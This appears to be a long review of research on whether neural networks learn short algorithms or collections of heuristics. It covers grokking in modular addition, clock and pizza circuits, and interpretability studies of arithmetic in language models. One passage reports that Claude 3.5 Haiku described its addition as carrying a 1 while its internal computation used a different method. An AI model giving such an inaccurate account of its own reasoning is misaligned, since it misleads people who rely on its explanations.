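This dispute is partly about what "search" means, and neither side offered experiments. Within a single pass through the network, the argument about computation is sound for short but slow programs, but it doesn't apply to column addition, which is short and fast.

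### Cheap rules win while data are few

When data are scarce, even an ideal learner that minimises description length can prefer a shortcut, meaning here an easy but unreliable clue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the cost of a rule p as

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its errors cost.

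Suppose a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. A rule about the background takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits per photograph to encode the labels. A rule about the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits, plus 0.1 per photograph. With 1,000 photographs, the background rule has the shorter total, at 600 bits against 1,100. Above 2,250 photographs, the shape rule has the shorter total, and with 10,000 it needs 2,000 bits against 5,100. With still more data, the shortest total can come from an even longer rule that also uses complicated clues about where each photograph came from. That rule predicts the training data better but may fail in a new place.

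To test this, the researchers trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour gave an easy but unreliable clue, and in some versions a watermark gave a reliable one that required memorising many patterns. As the data grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape in one version, and from shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all versions, although the real networks switched gradually.

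Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's complexity, L(p), with prequential coding, from the extra loss a network incurs while it learns the rule. By this measure, a simple rule is one that gradient descent learns quickly, and a hidden parity over 40 digits would count as extremely complex even though a short program can compute it. The experiment supports a trade-off between a rule's complexity in this sense and its accuracy, but it doesn't show that networks prefer rules with short programs.

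An explicit search for short programs needs fewer examples than gradient descent but much more computation. If a parity depends on ten of 100 positions, there are about 17 trillion possibilities. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 100 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But testing programs one by one takes far too long, as it does with Solomonoff's mixture.

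Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, use a language model to narrow the search. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the data. Their method was first called LLM-ERM and later LLM-PV. GPT-5 reads 100 labelled examples and writes up to five Python programs, and the method keeps the one that is most accurate on another 100 examples. For comparison, they trained transformers of 1 to 1.7 billion weights on the same 200 examples, either from scratch or after pretraining on text. The table gives accuracy on new inputs of length 100 for seven of the 13 tasks.

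| Task | Program search | Best transformer trained from scratch | Best pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all digits | 100% | 52.2% | 51.2% |
| Parity of ten hidden positions | 100% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| Is it a palindrome? | 100% | 51.6% | 49.7% |
| Do two kinds of bracket match? | 100% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| Is the number prime? | 100% | 58.8% | 58.9% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 80.6% | 56.0% | 60.3% |
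| Parity of a SHA-256 code | 50.1% | 51.0% | 51.2% |

Program search was perfect on ten of the 13 tasks. Training by gradient descent on more data didn't solve the problem. A smaller transformer fitted all 100,000 of its training examples but still did little better than chance on the ten hidden positions. When the researchers trained transformers on inputs of length 10 and tested them on longer ones, their accuracy fell towards chance, while many of the programs found by search worked at any length.

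GPT-5 is itself a neural network trained by gradient descent, on text that explains primes and palindromes many times over, so these results don't compare program search with neural networks. The lower score after adding 47, and the failure on SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input, suggest that the method works best when the right program is familiar. But the 200 examples clearly contained enough information, and training on them directly didn't extract it. The results also show that a large trained network can write the short program for a task that smaller networks fail to learn from the same examples.

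### The same function in different weights

Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a function, regardless of which program computes it. Gradient descent updates one implementation of that function, the network's current weights, so two networks can compute exactly the same function and still learn differently.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss on that input can be written as (ab − 1)². The network outputs 0 both when a = 0 and b = 0 and when a = 0 and b = 2. When both weights are 0, the slope of the loss is zero for each, so gradient descent never changes them. When b is 2, the slope for a is −4, so gradient descent increases a and the network begins to learn.

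Experiments with random weights provide only limited evidence for a simplicity bias, because they measure the complexity of the function a network computes, not the complexity of how the network computes it.

For numbers up to 999, column addition gives the same answers as a complete table of sums. But once a network has learned the table, its loss is close to zero, so the gradient carries almost no information about a shorter alternative. Replacing the table with the algorithm requires some other pressure, such as weight decay, and the algorithm must be able to develop while the network still relies on the table.

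## When do small networks replace memorised answers with an algorithm?

Some small networks memorise their training examples first and learn the rule behind them later. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this in *Grokking* (2022), using networks trained on small tables of mathematical operations. Accuracy on unseen entries rose from chance to perfect, sometimes long after the networks had fitted their training examples. The researchers called this grokking and found that networks with fewer examples needed more training to generalise.

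### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-understood case is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, as a clock does with 12. Modulo 113, 86 + 72 is 45, because 158 is 45 more than 113. There are 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each number had its own token, so nothing in the input showed that 86 comes after 85.

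The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training set, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers then worked out from the weights how the network was adding.

The network represents each number as a position on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. The network stores this position as a cosine and a sine, which together are known as a Fourier feature. Writing w for 2πk/113, the attention units and neurons combine the positions of a and b using two identities from trigonometry:

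cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This gives the position of a + b. A full turn leads back to the same point, so 158 lands exactly where 45 does. The output weights then give each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is 1 for the right remainder and lower for every other answer. Finally, the network adds up the scores from all its circles.

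A smaller case, 8 + 6 modulo 11, shows why one circle is not enough. The answer is 3. With k = 1, each number is 32.7 degrees further round the circle than the last. The angles for 8 and 6 are 261.8 and 196.4 degrees, which add up to one full turn plus 98.2 degrees, the position of 3. The table shows the scores of all 11 possible answers on three circles.

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
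|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 1.1 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.42 | −0.65 | −0.96 | −1.2 |
| 0 or 6 | −0.14 | −0.96 | 0.42 | −0.7 |
| 7 or 10 | −0.65 | −0.14 | 0.84 | 0.0 |
| 8 or 9 | −0.96 | 0.84 | −0.65 | −0.8 |

On each circle, two wrong answers score within 0.16 of the right one, but they are different answers each time. When the scores from all the circles are added, the right answer, 3, leads by 1.9.

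With a single circle, the right answer modulo 113 would score only 0.0015 higher than the next-best answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five were weighted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next-best answer about 2.6.

The evidence for this account is strong. The formula, with one adjustable strength for each of the five frequencies, explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million logits across all the sums. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except these frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the network's computation was making its predictions worse.

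Training found a compact program that uses the same few steps for all 12,769 sums, including the 70 per cent that a table of the training examples would lack. It isn't the shortest program, because (a + b) % 113, which a programmer would write, is shorter than anything with sines and cosines.

Nanda and colleagues also measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised answers and did not use the frequencies. Over the next 8,000, the algorithm grew steadily while the loss on both training and unseen sums stayed flat. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only at the end, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. Researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, so the measures are little help in predicting a jump on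 a task whose solution is still unknown.

### Why weight decay removes the table

The table and the algorithm add to the same logits, so the network can strengthen one and weaken the other without changing its answers. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay causes this shift because it favours whichever mechanism produces large logits from small weights. Suppose the table needs squared weights totalling 400 to produce a given margin between the logits of right and wrong answers, and the algorithm needs only 100. Replacing the table with the algorithm leaves the training loss unchanged and cuts the weight penalty by three quarters. Memorisation still comes first because the network learns the table faster.

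The table also needs larger weights as it stores more sums, while the algorithm needs weights of the same size however many sums there are. Below some critical number of examples, the table should therefore need smaller weights than the algorithm. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. The weights these networks needed to produce a given logit grew with the number of examples, unlike those in networks that had learned the algorithm.

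The theory also predicted that a network that had already learned the algorithm would lose it if training continued on too few examples, an effect nobody had reported. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they made no errors, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell sharply to almost zero, and the strength of weight decay made hardly any difference. They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical number. At least six of these ended with middling accuracy, as if the table and the algorithm were evenly matched.

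Such successful predictions are good evidence for the theory. Later work mostly agrees with it:

- Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared 384 training configurations and found that doubling the data brought generalisation about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width brought it only 1.2 times sooner.
- *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 7,560 runs of addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Some networks kept their memorised answers, some grokked, and some learned the training sums and then forgot them.
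- *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that several learning rules fit the training sums but don't generalise within 15,000 passes. Its explanation is that these rules can maintain weights that have no effect on the training answers, which weight decay would otherwise remove.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though, because other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in other kinds of model too, and suggests that, in general, it occurs when complex solutions are easy to reach from the starting point and simple ones are not.

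### Complexity rises, then falls

If an algorithm replaces memorised answers, the network should become simpler. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured networks' complexity by compressing them throughout training. Compressing the raw weights reveals little, because they are full of random detail left over from initialisation and training. The researchers first rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a fixed amount. They then compressed the result with bzip2, a standard compression program, to get an upper limit on the simplified network's Kolmogorov complexity.

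Small networks trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication or division modulo 113 became more complex while they memorised the answers and less complex as they began to generalise. Without regularisation (weight decay or another penalty on complexity), their complexity mostly stayed high and they never generalised.

This is the most direct evidence that grokking replaces a long description with a shorter one, but the measurement has weaknesses. In the main experiments, training penalised complicated weight matrices and added noise to the weights, so the training method caused part of the fall in complexity. A cruder version of the measure, which only rounded the weights, showed no clear rise and fall for addition and subtraction under ordinary weight decay. Even the simplest final networks were too complex for a standard theorem to guarantee any accuracy on new sums, so their measured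 descriptions were still far longer than a line of code.

DeMoss and colleagues also point out that small weights don't guarantee a simple network, because a network can store information in the later decimal places of its weights. Musat's theorem linking small weights to short programs rules this out by fixing the precision of the weights.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks don't all learn the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some added angles as described above, which the researchers call the clock algorithm. Others averaged the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle. For all pairs with the same sum modulo 59, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, so the network can read off the answer from the direction of the line. Because the lines divide the circle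 into slices, the researchers call this the pizza algorithm. Its score for an answer c is

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. A single pizza is therefore unreliable for sums of such pairs.

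The networks compensated for this by using several circles. When the researchers kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three it got 91.4 per cent right, and with six it got 100 per cent. In this sense the pizza network is an ensemble of fallible rules, although one short formula describes all of them.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Transformers with normal attention tended to learn the clock, and those whose attention was fixed at a constant value tended to learn the pizza. Many learned neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular representations. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

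McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They say each first-layer neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle and include the right one. Only the right answer belongs to all the sets. They compare this with the Chinese remainder theorem, by which 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. They prove that the number of circles needed to give the right answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that the two kinds of network compute the same function through different intermediate steps.

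This looks much like the votes for 158 in the first section, but here the neurons' rules differ only in frequency, starting angle and strength, so a short formula generates them all.

### A shared core

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for what independently trained networks have in common. The method finds directions along which a layer's activity both varies strongly and affects the answer. A small set of directions counts as an algorithmic core if the network still works with only those directions and performs near chance without them.

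Three small transformers learned to predict a random process with four states, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but in each network, 3 of the 64 dimensions of activity were enough to make the predictions. The activity in these three-dimensional cores matched almost perfectly across the networks after a change of coordinates. The cores also captured the main mathematical properties of the process.

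In transformers trained on addition modulo 53, a core formed at the moment of grokking. Schiffman fitted a simple linear rule to how the core's activity changed when an input number increased by 1, and the rule was a set of rotations. The method did not assume circles, so this result independently supports the analysis by Nanda and colleagues. The rotation frequencies differed between networks.

With continued weight decay, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the core stayed compact. The core grows under weight decay because the penalty depends on the square of each weight. If one frequency with a weight of 1 raises the right answer's score far enough above the others, the penalty is 1. Ten equally useful frequencies with weights of 0.1 raise it just as far for a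 total penalty of 0.1. Weight decay can therefore favour an algorithm over a table of memorised answers and still favour many redundant copies of that algorithm over one.

Schiffman also tested six pretrained language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in a late layer largely controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing activity along that direction cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along this direction were correlated across models, even models from different companies.

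A second test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". This task required two connected cores, totalling 16 to 143 dimensions depending on the model. A formula fitted to one model's cores partly predicted how another model's cores would respond to a change.

These results show that very different models can pass a decision through the same compact variable, but they give less evidence about how the models compute it. A direction for "plural" could get its value from one general rule about subjects, or from thousands of small rules about particular nouns and phrases.

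### From modular addition to language

The modular addition experiments show that gradient descent can find a compact, exact algorithm from a fraction of the possible examples, even when nobody specifies what kind of algorithm to find. But every number appeared in about 68 of the training sums, so the test sums were new pairings of numbers from the training data. The network has no token for 114, so unlike column addition, it can't be tested on larger numbers.

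Training a language model also differs in several ways:

- **Repetition.** The network saw each training sum about 10,000 times before it generalised. Most language models see most of their text about once.
- **A single clean rule.** Every sum follows the same rule without exceptions. Text mixes grammar, facts, errors and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation depends on a clear gap between a fast, inefficient solution and a slow, efficient one, and they expect language to involve many mechanisms with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.
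- **Strong regularisation.** Nanda and colleagues used much stronger weight decay than is usual for large language models, and their networks never grokked without some form of regularisation.

*Omnigrok* (2022) did find grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but it was weaker and needed an unusual set-up.

If a language model rarely sees the same text twice, it may have more reason to learn general rules, because memorising a passage does little to lower its later loss, while a general rule helps straight away. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the losses on training and unseen sums fell sharply together. A language model could therefore learn algorithms without showing the late jump that defines grokking.

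Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a delay between a model fitting its training text and improving on tests. They studied ten stages in the training of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters that sends each token through only a few of the many subnetworks, called experts, in each layer. Scores on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge began to rise steadily only after the loss on related training text had levelled off, and the timing varied by subject. Meanwhile, the model began to send related texts through more similar sequences of experts, which suggests that it was reusing more of its computation.

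However, Li and colleagues count a text as memorised once its loss is low and stable, which they acknowledge can happen before the model has trained on it. Low loss on a text the model hasn't seen is already a form of generalisation. They also fine-tuned the model at each stage before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the delay may therefore not come from pretraining alone.

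Muckatira and colleagues designed a cleaner test with much smaller models, of 35 to 130 million parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", and checked whether either phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammatical patterns, the main model took 100 to 900 more training steps to reach 80 per cent accuracy on the unseen phrases than on the seen ones. Most of the fall in the number of bits needed to encode the unseen phrases came during this delay. Dividing the same examples at random produced no such delay.

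The delay is real but short, and only these five patterns passed the filters applied to 67 sets of sentences. Phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could explain part of the difference. The models eventually applied the patterns to phrases they had never seen, so they weren't just recalling phrases. But the experiment can't distinguish one rule for agreement from many narrower rules that together cover most nouns and verbs.

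## How do language models do arithmetic?

The networks in the previous section learned a single operation and saw each sum thousands of times. A large language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict web pages, books and code, where sums are rare and come in many forms. Arithmetic is still the clearest test of the two hypotheses in these models, because it has a short, exact algorithm and its answers are easy to check.

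Most of the evidence comes from open models with about 6 to 9 billion parameters that had to answer without writing out any steps. They are far weaker than today's leading models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well AI can now calculate. But researchers can inspect their internal computations and trace a single subtraction from the prompt to the answer.

### Tracing 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues make the most detailed case for heuristics. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts, such as "226 − 68 =". Every number was a single token, and they located the arithmetic circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

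Researchers copied the activations of one component at a time from a run on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", into a run on another, such as "226 − 68 =". They then measured how much probability moved from the second prompt's answer, 158, to the first's, 38. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied information about one of the numbers or the operator to the equals sign. The first feed-forward layer processed the numbers at their own positions in the prompt, while the middle and later ones contributed to the answer at the equals sign. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe could reliably decode the answer at the equals sign only from layer 16 onwards.

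To test whether this circuit was enough, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside it with an average over many prompts, then measured how close the right answer's logit came to the highest logit. This score, called faithfulness, is 0 for a model with every part averaged out and 1 for the intact model. The circuit scored 0.96. That isn't the share of sums it got right, because a logit can be close to the highest one without being the highest.

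Most neurons in the circuit were unnecessary. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each middle or late layer were enough to keep faithfulness high. Roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, and several such patterns fit 226 − 68. Some neurons respond when the first number is even, though neurons that depend on only one of the numbers often write information for later layers to use instead of directly raising the scores of particular answers. The layer 24 neuron described in the first section responds to results between 150 and 180. Others respond to the remainder after division by a small number. Together, neurons that raise the scores of answers fitting their patterns can single out 158, much as the four invented rules did for 86 + 72.

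To classify the neurons, Nikankin and colleagues listed the prompts on which each one most raised the correct answer's logit. They counted a neuron as an example of a simple rule if this list overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the prompts the rule should cover. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation counted as heuristics. The researchers chose the rules after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human ideas of what makes a pattern simple shaped the categories.

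### Switching off the rules

If the model depends on these rules, removing one should mainly reduce accuracy on the sums it covers. The researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule and tested the model on 100 sums that fitted the rule and 100 that didn't. On sums that fitted, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. On the others it generally fell less. The model still answered most sums correctly because several types of rule contribute to each answer, and because some neurons don't respond to all the sums they should.

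In another test, the researchers worked out which rules should apply to a particular sum and switched off only the neurons that fitted those rules best. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. They could therefore predict which neurons the answer depended on from the numbers in the prompt alone. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that removing arithmetic neurons does comparatively little harm to many of a model's other abilities.

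Nikankin and colleagues repeated this test on Pythia-6.9B at different points in its training, from step 23,000, the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. Removing 25 matched neurons per layer cut accuracy to nearly zero at every stage. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each stage, the neurons from that set that had already formed accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the contribution of all heuristic neurons. There was no sign that an algorithm had replaced an older mechanism, as happens in grokking, but the test can't rule out a change before step 23,000.

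Llama3-8B seems to get sums wrong because its rules support the right answer too weakly, not because it lacks a rule. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more neurons whose rules matched the problem, on average, but the combined effect of those neurons in favour of the right answer was slightly weaker.

All four models can store several digits in one token. To do column arithmetic, a model that receives 226 as a single token would first have to recover the separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently.

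### One digit at a time

Another difficulty for models that write one digit at a time is that they start with the leftmost digit, which column addition produces last. The first digit of 147 + 255 is 4, but the first digit of 147 + 252 is 3, so the model has to account for the units digits before it writes anything.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) finds that models look only one column ahead to decide whether to carry. This is usually enough when adding two numbers. If the digits in the next column add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. The carry is uncertain only when they add up to 9, which happens for one pair of digits in ten. With four numbers, as much as 3 can carry over from further right, so the carry is uncertain whenever the next column's total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens three times in ten.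 This fits the paper's finding that the heuristic works fairly well for two numbers but fails for sums of more numbers.

Models seem to hold some information about carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines models' internal activity while they add several numbers. The activity forms ten clusters, one for each possible digit of the answer, and each cluster divides according to the amount carried in. Errors are common when the activity falls between clusters.

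Multiplication is harder. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 64,800 products of numbers with three to five digits, with each digit as a separate token. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the middle digits dropped, especially in longer products, to about 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

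Deng and colleagues propose that models build up a hierarchy of symbol patterns, first learning rules that use very few input digits and adding digits to a rule only when simpler rules fail. The last digit of 48 × 39 depends only on the 8 and the 9. Their product is 72, so the last digit is 2. A table of 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, would give the last digit of any product. The tens digit of 48 × 39 depends on all four input digits. Adding 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and the 7 carried from 72 gives 67, so the tens digit is 7. In a product of two five-digit numbers, a middle digit can depend on all ten input digits, and a rule that ignores even one of them is usually wrong.

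Deng and colleagues adapted this idea from Solomonoff induction, but they measure simplicity by the number of input digits a rule uses. By that measure, long multiplication is complex because it uses every digit, even though its program is short. Computing a middle digit of the product, like computing parity, is easy to program but hard to learn by gradient descent.

The researchers also trained the models on altered arithmetic, in which every sum was 15 too high or every product was four times too large, so that 13 × 10 was 520. Accuracy stayed within 3.7 points of that on ordinary arithmetic. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that the models match symbols rather than calculate. But a model with a working method for multiplication could also learn to multiply the result by four.

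The models' greater accuracy on the first and last digits than on the middle ones is weaker evidence against algorithms than Deng and colleagues suggest, because a network gradually learning long multiplication would probably also get those digits right first. The models also had to write the leading digit without any working. When Deng and colleagues trained them to write out intermediate steps for two-digit multiplication, accuracy rose from 73 per cent to between 86 and 98 per cent, depending on the method. The most accurate method was Egyptian multiplication, which works by repeated doubling and had the most steps.

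Training data and format can change what a network learns. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. The transformer used the positions of these spaces to represent the amount carried into each digit. According to the paper, this does not conflict with the heuristics in large pretrained models, "whose data never forced a systematic carry".

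### Adding on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add using a version of the clock algorithm that small networks learn for modular addition. When adding two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, among other models.

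The models represent a number n by its size and by its position on four circles. Their activity is roughly a weighted combination of nine quantities:

n, together with cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even. Combining a circle with a line that represents the number's size gives a helix.

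To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then used the formula to approximate the model's activity for the right number, and patched that in. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.2. Patching in the real activity raised it by 8.3, while an approximation from a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.1. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting the formula, the effect disappeared.

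In GPT-J, attention units mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy both numbers to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers. The table shows the positions for 36 + 59, counted in steps around each circle.

| Period of the circle | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
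| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Suppose the circles score possible answers as they do in the small networks, and all four count equally. The right answer, 95, scores 4. Its neighbours, 94 and 96, score only about 1.1, because their positions on the circles with shorter periods are wrong. But 85 and 105 score 3.8, since they differ from 95 only on the circle with period 100.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this description. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, as they should have been if the model was failing to carry. However, a set of heuristics with good last-digit rules and poor range rules would make the same mistakes, so we can't tell from these errors which description is right.

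Circles also make the model less sensitive to small inaccuracies. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representation of the numbers and tried to add by moving along it. Although the fit was almost perfect, this method got fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers are so close on a line that a slight error leads to the wrong one, but they are on opposite sides of a circle with period 2.

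Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the step at which GPT-J combines the two helices into one, although they suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks. The evidence is also weaker for Llama, where the helix for the sum had less effect than in the other models. They suggest that Llama may use the clock alongside other methods.

### An estimate and a last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They followed features, which are patterns of activity that a second, more readable network had learned to detect. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, with a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activating another for "the sum is near 92". The other found the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together,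 the two paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This method always gives the right answer if the last digit is right and the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. The first path is a heuristic, and the second is a lookup table for single digits, which people also memorise when they learn column addition. Together they form an exact procedure that works without carrying a 1.

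When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But it had used the same features as before to produce the answer. A model's explanation of how it adds needn't match its method, because it learns to explain addition from explanations in its training text but learns to add in whatever way lowers the loss.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and Claude predicted an end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped to predict the year 1995, because counting 36 volumes on from 1959 gives 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The component is itself a small table, but we would expect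 its use in so many kinds of text if the short-program hypothesis were true.

Features similar to Claude's exist in other models and can be found without Anthropic's method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked at all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It found single neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of the answer, and others for remainders, such as whether the answer is even.

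### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have answered by moving six places round it.

The researchers found a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry the result, and copied the activity along them from one prompt to another. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February. Such copying worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly unaided. Copying the other way, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, made the model answer 14 or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, copying in this direction produced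 the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never produced a month. Copying from two questions whose answer is March, one with a sum of 3 and the other with a sum of 15, produced different numbers.

The model had often added correctly even when it named the wrong month. For these questions, patching revealed the right sum in 63 per cent of interventions. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model could compute the correct sum of 30 internally and still fail to convert it to June. Someone checking only the final answers would have counted this as a failure of arithmetic.

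Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left accuracy at 86 per cent. The model used subsets of the same 28 neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours, plus one extra neuron for hours.

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None has a period of 7 or 12, which would suit weekdays or months. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two signals, and some neurons use one signal for each of the numbers being added. One neuron with period 5 has a signal for hours that are multiples of 5 and another for additions of 1, 6, 11 hours and so on. The outputs of a group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on one circle. When the researchers switched off the two neurons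 with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it, which are odd when the answer is even and vice versa.

They also set the circles directly to a sum they chose. For example, if a question asks which month is four months after March, setting the sum to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This generally worked for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, although the researchers had found the circles using only ordinary sums. However, they had to make the signal ten times its normal size, which suggests that other activity also affects the answer. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and questions that require addition, and they haven't explained how the model converts a sum of 14 into February.

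### Heuristic neurons or Fourier features?

The two descriptions may largely refer to the same neurons. For example, a neuron whose activity follows cos(2π(n − 8)/10), where n is the answer, is most active for answers ending in 8, less active for those ending in 7 or 9, and least active for those ending in 3. By itself, it is a fallible rule about last digits, but together with neurons that peak at other digits, it helps determine a position on a circle.

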